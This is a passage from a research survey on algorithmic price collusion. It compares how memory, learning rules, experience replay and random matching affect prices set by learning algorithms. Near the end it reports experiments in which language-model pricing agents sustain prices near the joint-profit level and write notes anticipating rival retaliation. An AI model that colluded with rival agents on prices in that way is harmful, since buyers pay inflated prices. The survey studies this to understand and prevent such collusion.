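The same method works against fictitious play. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' market with 21 prices, suppose a rival alternates between 0.36 and 0.217. A fictitious-play seller with ρ = 0.9 always expects the high price with a probability of at least 47%. Its expected profit from charging 0.347 is therefore at least 117, while undercutting both of the rival's prices earns only 104. The seller stays at 0.347, and the rival wins every second round by charging 0.217.

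A fictitious-play seller that remembers only its rival's last price is even easier to exploit. The rival can alternate between 0.36 and 0.334. After seeing 0.36, the forgetful seller charges 0.347 and loses to the rival's 0.334. After seeing 0.334, it charges 0.321 and wins because the rival has gone back to 0.36.

| Fictitious-play seller's memory | Rival alternates between | Average market price | Rival's average profit | Fictitious-play seller's average profit |
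|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9 | 0.36 and 0.217 | 0.28 | 58.5 | 123.5 |
| Last price only | 0.36 and 0.334 | 0.33 | 117 | 110.5 |

In the highest competitive equilibrium, each seller earns only 13. The rival's prices in the table follow a fixed schedule, so the rival never punishes the fictitious-play seller. The rival's high prices raise that seller's price because the seller treats each one as evidence about the rival's next price.

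### Does this explain the result for PPO?

PPO could have learned something similar when it faced weighted fictitious play in the round robin. The pairing's price index was 0.46, between the 0.375 from uniform random pricing and the 0.74 from the best fixed distribution. PPO also saw recent prices, so it could have learned when its rival's forecast was high enough to exploit. The large gains available from switching to a one-round best response also fit this explanation, because a seller has to give up some immediate sales to raise its rival's forecast.

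But the opportunity alone cannot explain why PPO kept prices high against this opponent and not against others. A seller that chose uniformly at random from the 21 prices would earn about 31 a round against an opponent that learned the best response, while the two sellers together earn only 26 at 0.126, the highest equilibrium price. PPO could therefore have gained by pricing at random against FTRL and regret matching, the other two algorithms that learned from its price, yet both pairings ended at competitive prices.

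Weighted fictitious play may have been easier to influence because it reacts quickly. With ρ = 0.9, a few high prices from PPO can change its price within a few rounds, so charging them would soon raise PPO's profits. FTRL adds up the results of all past rounds, so a few more have little effect after a long history. Forgetting would then explain PPO's success, but an average price of 0.219 could also come from a cycle in which neither seller had learned to influence the other. Runs with retention factors closer to 1 would help separate the two explanations. If PPO depends on quick reactions, prices should fall as the other seller's memory grows.

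## High prices from correlated learning, without retaliation

Sellers can reach high prices without foresight if each mistakes a joint price movement for the effect of its own price. In the linear market, a seller who takes a rival's price of 1.67 as given earns the most by charging 1.08. If the seller instead believes that the rival will match whatever it charges, its best price is 1.67. Two sellers whose prices have recently moved together have data that seem to support this belief, even if neither has ever reacted to the other.

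### Two ways to forecast a rival

Cho and Williams give each firm two models of its rival. The firm knows its own demand and works out the best price under each model. It then charges a weighted average of the two prices plus a small random shock, which is independent of its rival's shock.

The averaging model treats the rival's price as a constant m. After seeing the rival charge p′, the firm updates

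new m = m + (1 − ρ)(p′ − m).

This is the version that amounts to fictitious play in the linear market. The factor 1 − ρ, called the gain, is usually 0.01.

The reaction model forecasts the rival's price as a + sp, where p is the firm's own price. The slope s is how much the firm expects the rival's price to rise when its own rises by 1. The forecast error is e = p′ − a − sp, and the update is

new (a, s) = (a, s) + (1 − ρ) R⁻¹ (1, p) e.

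R is a two-by-two matrix of running averages of 1, p and p², which the firm updates with the same gain. The result is a least-squares regression in which older rounds count for less. If the firm's own price has varied little, R⁻¹ is large, and even a small joint movement can change the slope a lot.

The best price under the reaction model is (1 + 0.7a)/(2(1 − 0.7s)). A positive slope makes raising the price look less costly, because the firm expects its rival to follow and send back some of the lost buyers. If both firms believe in the same slope and their forecasts turn out right, they charge

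p = 1/(1.3 − 0.7s).

| Slope both firms believe in | Price at which their forecasts are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.67 |

Without shocks, two firms could stay at any price in the table, since neither would see anything that contradicted its belief. With independent shocks, the firms see that when one's price rises by chance, the other's does not follow, so the estimated slope falls. Cho and Williams prove that if firms weight all past rounds equally, both models lead to the Nash price.

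### How a coincidence grows

Independent shocks are sometimes correlated by chance. With ρ = 0.99, the estimated slope between two unrelated series of shocks has a standard deviation of about 0.07. Suppose an unusual run of shocks raises both firms' slopes to 0.2 while prices still average 0.77. Each firm then charges 0.83. Both prices have risen by 0.06 at once, which looks like strong evidence that the two prices move one for one. Both slopes increase again, and so do the next prices.

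In the simulations, prices get close to the joint-profit level within a few rounds. They stop rising when the slopes are close to 1, because the firms then have no reason to charge more. Once prices stop rising together, the independent shocks dominate the data again and the slopes decline. One firm then cuts its price sharply, while the other holds its price for a time before undercutting the first. Chance determines which firm cuts first. The pattern resembles a cartel that collapses into a price war.

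When one or both firms use the averaging model, each firm's average profit is 0.591, almost exactly the Nash profit. When both use the reaction model, it rises to 0.680, a profit index of 0.36. Firms give more weight to the model with the higher average profit, so both end up relying almost entirely on the reaction model.

These episodes are much rarer when memory is longer, because coincidences are more likely to cancel out in a longer record. When the gain, 1 − ρ, is small, the expected wait for an episode is roughly e^(S/(1 − ρ)), where S depends on the market and the size of the shocks. Halving a small gain therefore roughly squares the wait. Forgetting can thus raise the average price when firms estimate a rival's reactions, whereas it only speeds up the approach to the Nash price when firms average past prices.

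Smaller shocks make the episodes more frequent, even though shocks start them. Shrinking both firms' shocks leaves the typical chance slope at 0.07 but lowers the slope that the firms need for a climb to sustain itself, because even a slight joint increase then stands out from the noise. A condition in Cho and Williams's proof puts the required slope at about 0.03 if the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.05, and at 0.13 if it is 0.1.

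Firms that use the averaging model have no such threshold, because their best responses rise by only 35% as much as their forecasts. With shocks of standard deviation 0.05 and ρ = 0.99, the paper's formula implies that both firms' forecasts would take on the order of e^42,000 rounds to drift from 0.77 to 1.67. Fictitious play with constant forgetting therefore won't realistically reach the joint-profit price in this market.

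### Sellers who ignore their rivals

A seller can make the same mistake without forecasting its rival. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies sellers who have to estimate their demand from noisy sales. An "oblivious" seller fits a line relating its sales to its own price and leaves the rival's price out.

In the linear market, a seller's sales fall by 1 when it raises its price by 1 and rise by 0.7 when its rival does. If the rival's price has tended to rise by s whenever the seller's rose by 1, the seller's regression combines the two effects and estimates a loss of only 1 − 0.7s, so demand looks less sensitive to price than it is. Under Wu and Zeevi's equations, two such sellers in this market settle at 1/(1.3 − 0.7s), the same prices as in the table above. Cho and Williams's firms make a different error, overestimating their influence on the rival, but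 it has the same effect on price.

Wu and Zeevi's sellers forget nothing, so short memory isn't necessary for this error. The error depends instead on whether they keep experimenting. If their random price changes fade over time, early joint movements can have a lasting influence. Wu and Zeevi prove that each seller's average price then converges, but the limit depends on chance events during learning. When two simulated sellers explored equally, most runs ended above the Nash price, but when one explored much more than the other, prices clustered near it.

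Exploration that never fades removes the error because it keeps changing each seller's price independently of the other's. Wu and Zeevi prove that prices converge to the Nash price if exploration is strong enough, and their simulations converge even when it is far weaker than the proof requires. In the linear market, however, random price changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 cost a seller 0.01 a round.

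A cheaper option is to include the rival's price in the regression, as Wu and Zeevi's "informed" sellers do. These sellers forecast the rival's next price as the average of all its past prices, so they are in effect fictitious-play sellers who also have to learn demand. If all sellers are informed, prices converge to the Nash level even as exploration fades, provided it doesn't fade at very different rates across sellers. Switching from the oblivious model to the informed one also raises a seller's long-run profit if oblivious sellers never stop exploring. Wu and Zeevi therefore interpret high prices among oblivious sellers as a failure to learn, not as collusion.

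### Learning only from the price charged

Other algorithms keep one value for each price and choose the price with the highest value, without estimating demand or reactions. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares two ways of updating these values. Under asynchronous updating, an algorithm that charges 7 changes only its value for 7. Under synchronous updating, it also observes the rival's price of 8, works out what every other price would have earned against 8, and changes all its values. Fictitious play is synchronous in this sense, because its record of rivals' prices lets it evaluate prices it did not charge.

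Asker and colleagues simulated two sellers of identical goods in a winner-takes-all market with a cost of 2, a monopoly price of 10 and 100 permitted prices. The sellers gave no weight to future profits. In 100 runs, the median price soon fell to the Nash level, just above 2, under synchronous updating, but settled far higher under asynchronous updating.

Two asynchronous sellers can get stuck at any price that both currently value most. Suppose both charge 8 and split the single unit of demand, earning 3 each. Charging 7.9 would earn 5.9. But if a seller last tried 7.9 when its rival was charging less, it earned nothing, so it may still give 7.9 a low value and have no reason to try it again. A synchronous seller would see that its rival is charging 8, calculate that 7.9 would earn 5.9, and undercut.

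Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain why such errors tend to favour high prices. In one example, two sellers with no costs can each charge 2 or 0.5. They earn 1 each if both charge 2, and 0.625 each if both charge 0.5. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing, so a seller always earns more by charging 0.5, whatever the other charges.

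Suppose that after each round, a seller moves its value for the price it just charged 5% of the way towards the profit it earned. Two sellers, A and B, have been charging 2, and A's experiments have just made 0.5 look slightly better than 2. If neither experiments further, their values at the start of each round are as follows.

| Round | A's value of 2 | A's value of 0.5 | B's value of 2 | B's value of 0.5 | Prices charged (A, B) |
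|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.5, 2 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 1.022 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 0.950 | 0.972 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 2, 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.950 | 0.983 | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.950 | 0.952 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.950 | 0.936 | 2, 2 |

B also drops its price to 0.5 after one round without sales. Both then learn that 0.5 earns little when the other seller charges it too. Their values for 2 stay high because they rarely charge 2 alone, and by round 7 both have returned to it. A seller that later experiments with 0.5 will again earn 1.25, and after enough of these experiments the cycle repeats.

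The sellers experiment independently, but their estimates are correlated because each seller's profit depends on both prices. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Neither seller remembers past prices, so neither can punish the other.

Synchronous updating removes the link. In round 2, both sellers would calculate that charging 2 would have earned nothing, so their values for 2 would start falling towards zero. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that an algorithm that updates its values for all actions at the same rate learns the dominant action whenever the game has one. In games where repeatedly eliminating dominated actions leaves each player with a single action, such algorithms learn the equilibrium if they explore only a little.

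Exploration can also break the link, but it may take a lot. In another of their games, two players earn 3.6 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3.8 and the other 1.8. For two algorithms that start with the same values, cooperation is certain to disappear only if they choose at random in at least two-thirds of rounds. In the simulations, they chose at random in 10% of rounds and cooperated most of the time.

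Asker and colleagues likewise find that experimentation lowers prices only somewhat. They let asynchronous sellers experiment for twice as long as learning had taken without experiments, then stopped the experiments and waited for prices to settle. Telling the algorithms that demand falls as price rises lowered prices much more. A seller that sells nothing at 7, for example, can infer that it would have sold nothing at 8, 9 or 10 either, and can lower its value estimates for all those prices at once.

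When sellers care about future profits and can respond to past prices, synchronous updating can also lead to prices above the Nash level, though much lower than under asynchronous updating. Asker and colleagues then removed the sellers' ability to respond to past prices, which rules out punishment, and much of the gap between the settled prices and the Nash price remained. This suggests that some of the high prices usually attributed to retaliation between Q-learning algorithms come from the way the algorithms update their values.

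### Experiments that happen together

Correlation can also come from the timing of sellers' choices. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) study pairs of algorithms that see only their own choices and profits. Each algorithm values a price by the average profit it has earned at that price so far. A seller earns 1 by undercutting a high price, 0 when undercut, c when both prices are high, and d when both are low, with 1 > c > d > 0.

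Let x be the share of a seller's high-price rounds in which the rival also charged the high price, and let y be the share of its low-price rounds in which the rival also charged the low price. Douglas and colleagues call these shares synchronicity. The high price averages cx and the low price 1 − (1 − d)y, so the high price looks better if

cx + (1 − d)y > 1.

If the sellers choose independently with the same fixed probabilities, x and y add up to 1. The left side is then below 1, so the low price looks better. Douglas and colleagues prove that the high price looks better only if the sellers' choices are positively correlated.

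The outcome depends on the price at which the sellers match, as well as how often they match. Suppose c = 0.5 and d = 0.25, and the sellers match in 10 of 12 rounds, with each undercutting the other once. If all ten matches are at the high price, each seller charges the low price only when it undercuts its rival, so the low price averages 1 and the high price 0.45. If five matches are at each price, the low price averages 0.375 and the high price 0.42. Rounds in which both sellers charge the low price can therefore lead them to prefer the high one.

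How the algorithms explore determines whether their choices stay correlated:

| Exploration by both sellers | Do they learn to prefer the high price? |
|---|---|
| None at random, identical rules | Always |
| Random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero | Sometimes |
| Random for a fixed number of rounds, then none | Sometimes, but exponentially less often as the random phase gets longer |
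| Random with a constant probability | Never in the long run |

Two identical algorithms without randomness always make the same choice once they have the same history. They therefore get no data on what undercutting earns, and compare only c with d. The UCB pair in the round robin kept prices high for much the same reason.

Two UCB sellers can learn to charge high prices even when they aren't perfectly symmetric. Douglas and colleagues gave the sellers different exploration settings, and 41% of 73,000 simulated games still ended with both preferring the high price. The share was 38% when one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other. Noise in demand is more disruptive than these asymmetries. In a market with logit demand and 100 prices, UCB pairs learned to charge the maximum price when demand had no noise, but generally charged much less when it did.

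The result for constant exploration seems to conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza, whose algorithms cooperated while choosing at random 10% of the time. Forgetting may partly explain the difference. Douglas and colleagues' sellers weight all past profits equally, while Banchio and Mantegazza's algorithms use a fixed learning rate, so old profits lose weight. The two papers also measure different outcomes. Douglas and colleagues count a pair of sellers only if both prefer the high price in every round after some point, which excludes pairs that keep cycling between prices. Neither paper varies the weight on old profits while keeping everything else the same.

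### Which assumptions exclude this route

None of these papers studies a large, randomly matched population, but their equations suggest what would happen in one. Suppose that many sellers use Cho and Williams's reaction model and meet in random pairs. A seller's shocks might happen to line up with those of the rivals it meets, leading it to estimate a slope of 0.2 and raise its price to 0.83. With only two sellers, the same coincidence would be in both records, so the rival would raise its price too. In the population, the seller's next rivals have seen other prices and still charge about 0.77. Because they don't match its higher price, the seller's estimate of the slope falls back. Perepelitsa's independence assumption therefore prevents a coincidence in one seller's record from causing a joint price rise.

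The deterministic limit removes the coincidences. Memory is unlimited there, so chance slopes shrink to zero and the wait for an episode becomes infinite, even with two sellers. The lack of such episodes in Perepelitsa's equation is therefore not evidence that a small market with ρ = 0.99 would lack them too.

Neither assumption rules out movements shared by the whole population. If all sellers started with the same slope, above the threshold, prices would move towards 1.67 once and then return to 0.77 under Cho and Williams's equations for average behaviour. Spontaneous coupling can also persist in the deterministic limit. Banchio and Mantegazza's equations for two algorithms with identical starting values would also describe a large population in which every seller starts with those values. Differences between sellers would probably break up this coupling, because a seller who returned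 to the high price before the others would lose its sales.

Sellers who use fictitious play avoid these errors with or without random matching, because they do not estimate their influence on the rival or keep outdated values for prices they have stopped charging. Random matching matters more for sellers who use other learning rules.

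## Which memory settings raise or lower prices in pricing agents

The population model has one memory setting, the weight a seller gives to old observations of its rivals. Pricing algorithms and language models have several others. Researchers call most of them memory, but they do different things.

| Setting | What the agent keeps | Counterpart of the retention factor ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on old observations (fictitious play) | Weighted counts of rivals' prices | ρ itself |
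| Learning rate α (Q-learning) | An estimated payoff for each state and price | 1 − α, but only when an entry is updated |
| State memory | The last few prices, to which the agent can respond | None |
| Experience replay | Past rounds, which the agent trains on again | The size of the store and the rule for drawing from it |
| History window (language model) | A list of recent rounds in the prompt | The length of the window |
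| Summary (language model) | Statistics for each price charged | The period covered |
| Notes (language model) | Text that the model rewrites at each decision | None |

Suppose a rival cut its price for one round, ten rounds ago. In a fictitious-play record with ρ = 0.9, that observation still has 35% of its original weight. A Q-learning algorithm with one round of state memory can no longer respond to the cut, but the cut may still affect its payoff estimates. A language model with a five-round window no longer has the cut in its input, unless its notes mention it.

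### Learning rates

With α = 0.15, an entry in a Q-learning table has an effective memory of about 7 updates, the same as for ρ = 0.85 in fictitious play. But the entry holds an estimated payoff rather than a belief about the rival, and old information in it loses weight only when the algorithm updates that entry. For a fictitious-play seller with ρ = 0.85, the initial information has almost no weight after 50 rounds, while a Q-learning seller that has not charged 1.62 for 50,000 rounds still has its old estimates for that price unchanged.

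Calvano and colleagues tried values of α from 0.025 to 0.25, or effective memories of 40 to 4 updates, and every setting gave a profit index between 0.70 and 0.90. The index tended to be highest when α was low and the algorithms explored a lot, so longer memory of payoffs went with slightly higher profits. Lowering α too far reversed the effect, possibly because the algorithms then never get away from their starting values. After 20 updates, the starting value still has a weight of 60% if α is 0.025, compared with 4% if α is 0.15.

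Patience also affects how quickly a Q-learning algorithm forgets. In a steady state, the current profit makes up a share α(1 − δ) of the updated estimate. With α = 0.15, this share rises 13-fold, from 0.0075 to about 0.10, when δ falls from 0.95 to 0.35. The experiment in which lower patience removed most of the extra profit therefore also gave new profits much more weight. A cleaner test would lower α along with δ to keep this share constant.

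### State memory

Changing an algorithm's state memory also changes the size of its table. With two sellers and 15 prices, the table has one state without state memory, 225 states with one past round, and 50,625 with two.

When Calvano and colleagues removed state memory, the profit index ended only slightly above the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce. This would be expected if high prices depend on retaliation. But removing state memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 entries to 15. With the same exploration, random choices would update each entry about 4,500 times instead of 20, so the algorithms would learn the payoffs of their prices much more accurately. In the winner-takes-all market of Asker and colleagues, prices stayed well above the Nash level even without state memory.

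Lengthening state memory has the opposite side effect, because each table entry is explored less. With two rounds of memory, the table has about 759,000 entries, and the same exploration would visit each one only 0.1 times on average. Calvano and colleagues give no profit figure for longer memory in the article itself, but argue that one round may limit collusion very little. With 225 possible price pairs, the last prices can indicate how far a punishment has progressed.

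In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda gave two Q-learning sellers unequal state memories. The sellers take turns setting prices for identical goods that cost nothing to produce. They can charge seven prices from 0 to 1 in steps of one-sixth. The cheaper seller serves the whole market, and demand is 1 minus that seller's price. Joint profit is highest at a price of 0.5. Siegieda ran each pairing 1,000 times, with 500,000 rounds per run, and used the results from the last 50,000 rounds.

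| Outcome | One round against one | One round against none | One round against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers stay at 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Both stay at 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both stay at or near 1/2 | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both stay at or near 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Prices cycle | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Average posted price | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Average of the lower price | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

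The averages in the last two rows combine Siegieda's figures for each outcome.

Cycles were rarer in both of Siegieda's pairings with unequal memory than in the equal pairing. The average price fell by almost half against a rival without memory, but prices rose in the other unequal pairing. Siegieda concludes that unequal memory stabilises collusion. Siegieda also writes that prices were higher against the rival without memory than in the equal pairing, but the paper's own figures show that they were lower.

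The price of 1/6 is also a Nash price in the one-round game, where each seller earns 0.069 and would earn nothing by changing its price alone. Siegieda counts 1/6 as slightly supracompetitive because the benchmark, a price cycle between far-sighted sellers, yields only 0.061. By the one-round standard, about three-quarters of the runs with a memoryless seller ended at a competitive price. The lack of cycles is also unsurprising, because a seller with only one state prefers the same price in every round until its estimates change.

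The pairing with two-round memory provides better support for Siegieda's conclusion. The average posted price rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. But buyers pay the lower of the two prices, and that rose from 0.38 to 0.42 because fewer runs cycled. In the remaining cycles, the seller with the longer memory earned 0.132 a round and its rival earned 0.059. Siegieda did not test two sellers that both had two-round memory, so the increase could come from more memory in the market rather than from the difference between the sellers.

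### Replaying stored experience

Ordinary Q-learning uses each round for one update and then discards it. With experience replay, the algorithm stores each round's state, its price, its profit and the next state, and can train on the same round many times. Designers can then choose which stored rounds it trains on, by age or by other criteria.

In *Understanding algorithmic collusion with experience replay* (Han, 2021), two sellers in the logit market used deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. After every round, each seller trained on 128 stored rounds, which were drawn at random from the last 2,000 in one version and were the latest 128 in the other. Each stored round is used about 128 times in both versions, but the average age of the rounds used is about 1,000 rounds in the first and 64 in the second, so the comparison comes close to varying only the age of the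 experience.

With random replay, prices ended near the Nash level. In the last 500 of a million rounds, one seller in a typical run charged between 1.43 and 1.63, averaging 1.50, with a price index of 0.06. At any given time, its pricing rule gave the same price whatever the sellers had charged before. When Han forced one seller to cut its price, both returned to their usual prices in the next round, so there was no sign of punishment.

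Training on the latest rounds raised prices only slightly. The paper's results section reports prices just above 1.51 (an index of 0.08), well short of the 1.78 (0.68) common in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Its abstract, however, says that favouring recent experience easily restores higher prices. Training on the latest rounds also led each seller to settle on one or two prices instead of six.

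Han attributes the difference to the order of events. A rival's pricing changes slowly, so recent rounds predict its next move well, while random replay mixes them with outdated ones and makes coordination harder. That may explain the small increase, but most of the gap to 1.78 remains, so something else about the neural network or how it learns must account for the rest.

Random replay had a weaker effect on table-based Q-learning. In 500 runs, Han updated the table with a randomly chosen past round instead of the latest one. Low prices became more common, but so did prices of 1.91 or more, and many runs still ended well above the Nash price.

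Choosing which experience to keep by its outcome affects prices much more than choosing it by age. In another version, Han had each deep Q-learning seller store only the rounds in which it earned no more than its rival. Both sellers soon charged 1.79, an index of 0.70, again without any punishment. The lower-priced seller earns more in this market, so the store leaves out every round in which the seller undercut its rival, and the seller never trains on the profits from undercutting. This probably explains the high prices. Identical UCB sellers have a similar gap in their data.

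Han (2025), in *Algorithmic pricing with independent learners and relative experience replay*, replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a gradual one. The algorithm ranks stored rounds by how often the seller earned less than its rival after charging the same price in the same state. It then draws a round of rank r with probability proportional to e^(λr). A positive λ makes the seller train more often on situations in which it tends to earn less than its rival, and a negative λ on those in which it tends to earn more.

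With table-based Q-learning and ten runs per setting, λ = 0.02 gave an average profit index of 0.83, while λ = −0.002 gave profits that were mostly below the Nash level. With deep Q-learning, random replay again led to prices near the Nash level, and a strongly positive λ raised them. The effect of replay itself is less clear in the table-based version, because the runs with λ = 0 stored only one round and so amounted to ordinary Q-learning.

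When Han paired table-based sellers with λ = 0.02 from separate runs, they still charged close to the joint-profit price, unlike ordinary Q-learning sellers. Random matching alone would therefore probably not bring their prices down. High prices cannot arise this way in fictitious play, because each seller counts every rival price it sees, whatever profit it made that round.

### A language model's view of the past

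A language model that sets prices gets its information about the market's past from its prompt. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that such models could sustain prices above the competitive level in markets with differentiated products. Their models received a detailed history that included the rival's prices, and set a new price every round.

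Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues rebuilt this setup and changed parts of it to see which mattered. In their control version, two copies of Gemini 3 Flash Preview compete in the logit market. Each round, each model receives its own price, its rival's price, its sales and its profit for each of the last 100 rounds, along with the notes it wrote in the previous round. It then writes new notes, which replace the old ones, and sets a price. The prompt instructs it to maximise long-run profit. Every version had five runs, in which each model made 300 decisions.

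| Version | Price index over the last 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Control | 0.97 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| History summarised | 0.53 |
| History summarised and rival's price hidden | 0.31 |
| Choice of 21 prices, history of 100 rounds | 1.09 |
| Choice of 21 prices, history of 5 rounds | 1.13 |
| Probabilities over 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Probabilities, summary and hidden rival price | 0.24 |
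| The same, with a decision every 50 rounds | 0.14 |

The last version, the full summarised deployment, had an index of 0.13 over the final third of its 15,000 rounds. Its summary covers 250 rounds instead of 100. The versions with 21 prices use slightly different benchmarks from the control, so the best comparison is between the five-round and 100-round histories on the same grid.

Summarising the history roughly halved the index. The summary has one row for each price the model charged, with its average sales and profit at that price, a recent trend and the rival's average price. It covers the same 100 rounds as the full history but loses most of their order, so it is hard to detect from the summary that the rival cut its price just after the model did. All five runs with a summary ended with a lower index than any control run. Hiding the rival's price had a similar average effect but was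 much less consistent, with the index ranging from about 0.25 to 0.93 across runs.

Cutting the history from 100 rounds to 5 did not lower prices. Those windows have the same total weight as fictitious-play records with ρ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.8, so this experiment comes closest to varying the retention factor. But the test is imperfect because the model can still pass on older information through its notes. By the end of these runs, both models were also charging the same price in every round, so 5 rounds gave much the same information as 100. A test with shifting prices and no notes would be more informative about forgetting.

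Bichler and colleagues searched the models' notes for references to the rival's behaviour, such as starting a price war or returning to a high price. The notes suggest that some models predicted retaliation. When given the full history, a model sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because it predicted that the rival would charge less later.

| Information shown to the model | Share of notes that refer to the rival's behaviour |
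|---|---|
| Full history, rival's price visible | 96% to 99% |
| Summary, rival's price visible | 82% |
| Full history, rival's price hidden | 45% |
| Summary, rival's price hidden | 3% to 6% |

The share of notes that mention rivals does not track prices closely. Summarising the history led to nearly the same average price as hiding the rival's price, although the models wrote about their rivals far more often with the summary. The notes may also misrepresent what drives a model's choices.

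In the versions with high prices, the two sellers could together have earned another 14 to 18 a round if each had switched to its best response, compared with total profits of about 67. They were therefore not close to a one-round equilibrium, which is consistent with expected retaliation. But Bichler and colleagues did not test whether a price cut would have been profitable once the rival had reacted. High prices could also have persisted because the models stopped searching for better ones. In the last 50 rounds of the control runs, they repeated their previous price 92% of the time.

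### Different markets and opponents

A similar contrast appeared in the winner-takes-all market. In five runs of 300 rounds, Gemini models that saw full histories and rival prices, and could charge any price rather than one from a list of 21, kept the market price at 0.322 on average, an index of 0.85. Models that chose probabilities from summaries, without seeing the rival's price, ended at 0.113, an index of 0.05. This second group had two versions, one deciding every 25 rounds and the other every 50, each with ten runs of 2,000 rounds. The experiment doesn't show which setting caused the difference, because several changed at once.

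Summaries do not keep prices low against every opponent. Bichler and colleagues paired a model that had a full history with one that used a summary to choose probabilities in every round. When each model saw the other's price, the average market price in the last 100 rounds was 0.356, just below the maximum of 0.36. The model with the full history stayed at the maximum, and the other undercut it in a third of rounds. When the model with the summary could not see its rival's price, the average was 0.260 and prices kept rising and falling. The model with the summary earned 66% of the profit in the first case and 71% in the second. Each pairing had only one run.

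Two runs with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, also produced high prices. In both runs, one copy of the model had a full history and the other a summary, and each saw the other's price. In the run with reasoning switched off, both copies stayed at 0.36 in almost every round. In the run with medium reasoning, the market price averaged 0.335, but the copy with the full history earned 96% of the profit.

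Fictitious play was a harder opponent. When Bichler and colleagues paired a Gemini model with a forgetful fictitious-play seller in the winner-takes-all market, the model earned 46% of total profit over 100 rounds and about 35% in the last 40. When the model charges high prices, the fictitious-play seller raises its forecast and can then take the sales by charging slightly less. Fictitious play does not always bring prices down, since it and PPO ended at fairly high prices when they met in the round robin. The Gemini pairing was a single short run, so it cannot show where prices would have settled.

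The researchers also tested whether fictitious play could predict a language model's choices. They used the version of the model that chooses probabilities every 25 rounds from a summary, without seeing the rival's price, and compared its choices with those of several simple rules.

| Rule | Error in predicting the model's next choice, as a share of the price range | Error in the final average price |
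|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play with forgetting | 15.6% | 0.042 |
| Search among recently profitable prices, with inertia | 4.9% | 0.020 |

The second rule mostly repeats its recent prices, favours prices that have just earned well, and tries few that are much higher. When it updates its score for a price, the newest profit gets 82% of the weight, so it forgets old payoffs quickly. Fictitious play did worse even though it received the rival's prices, which the language model never saw. For this version, at least, a retention factor on beliefs about rivals does not describe memory well. The researchers did not fit either rule to the models with full histories, whose high prices most need explaining.

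Bichler and colleagues cite *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by Jussi Keppo and others, as further evidence that the way firms deploy language models can reduce or end collusion between them.

### How the results compare with the population model

In linear and logit markets, the population model predicts competitive prices in the long run, however quickly sellers forget. Besides differing from the model in memory, the experiments match two fixed sellers, and most use other learning rules, so a mismatch cannot be attributed to memory alone. Even when a memory setting has little effect in an experiment, as the model predicts, prices can be much higher than the model predicts.

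| Setting changed | Effect on prices or profits | Population model's prediction | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention factor on rivals' past prices | No experiment varies it in a large population | No long-run effect in linear or logit markets; can change the average price when prices cycle | Untested |
| Learning rate from 0.025 to 0.25 | Profit index stays between 0.70 and 0.90 | Competitive prices at any rate of forgetting | On the small effect, but not on the price level |
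| No state memory instead of one round | Profit index falls from 0.85 to slightly above 0.12 | No effect, because sellers ignore future profits | No |
| One seller has no state memory | Average posted price falls from 0.42 to 0.23 | No effect | No |
| One seller has two rounds of state memory | Average posted price rises from 0.42 to 0.44, with fewer cycles | No effect | Roughly on the average price, but not on cycles |
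| Recent instead of random replay | Prices rise slightly from near the Nash level | No long-run effect | Nearly |
| Replay selected by relative profit | Profits near the joint-profit level or below the Nash level | None, because sellers count every observation | Not comparable |
| Language model's history cut from 100 rounds to 5 | Price index changes from 1.09 to 1.13 | Competitive prices with either length | On the small effect, but not on the price level |
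| Language model's history summarised | Price index falls from 0.97 to 0.53 | Little effect, because forecasts need only the frequencies of rivals' prices | No |
| Rival's price hidden from language models | Price index falls from 0.97 to 0.56 | None, because fictitious play requires rivals' prices | Not comparable |

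## Few fixed rivals compared with many changing ones

The population model assumes that each seller keeps meeting new rivals. Most pricing experiments pair the same two sellers for a whole run, so they can't show whether high prices depend on having a fixed rival. A few experiments change the number of sellers or give trained sellers new rivals.

### Why retaliation weakens in a crowd

Suppose again that sellers in the linear market can charge only 1.67 or 0.77. Two sellers at the high price earn 0.83 each. A seller that cuts its price gains 0.24 in that round, and if its rival charges 0.77 whenever they meet again, it loses 0.24 at each later meeting. With one fixed rival, the loss comes every round, so the threat works if patience δ is at least 0.5. If N sellers meet in random pairs, the same two meet only once in N − 1 rounds on average, and the threat works only if

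δ ≥ (N − 1)/N.

The threshold is 0.9 for ten sellers and 0.999 for a thousand. Even this assumes that the victim recognises the seller that undercut it.

Sellers could respond to the average price in the market instead, but one seller hardly moves it. If 1,000 sellers charge 1.67 and one drops to 1.08, the average falls by 0.0006. If each price also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.0016, which is enough to hide the cut.

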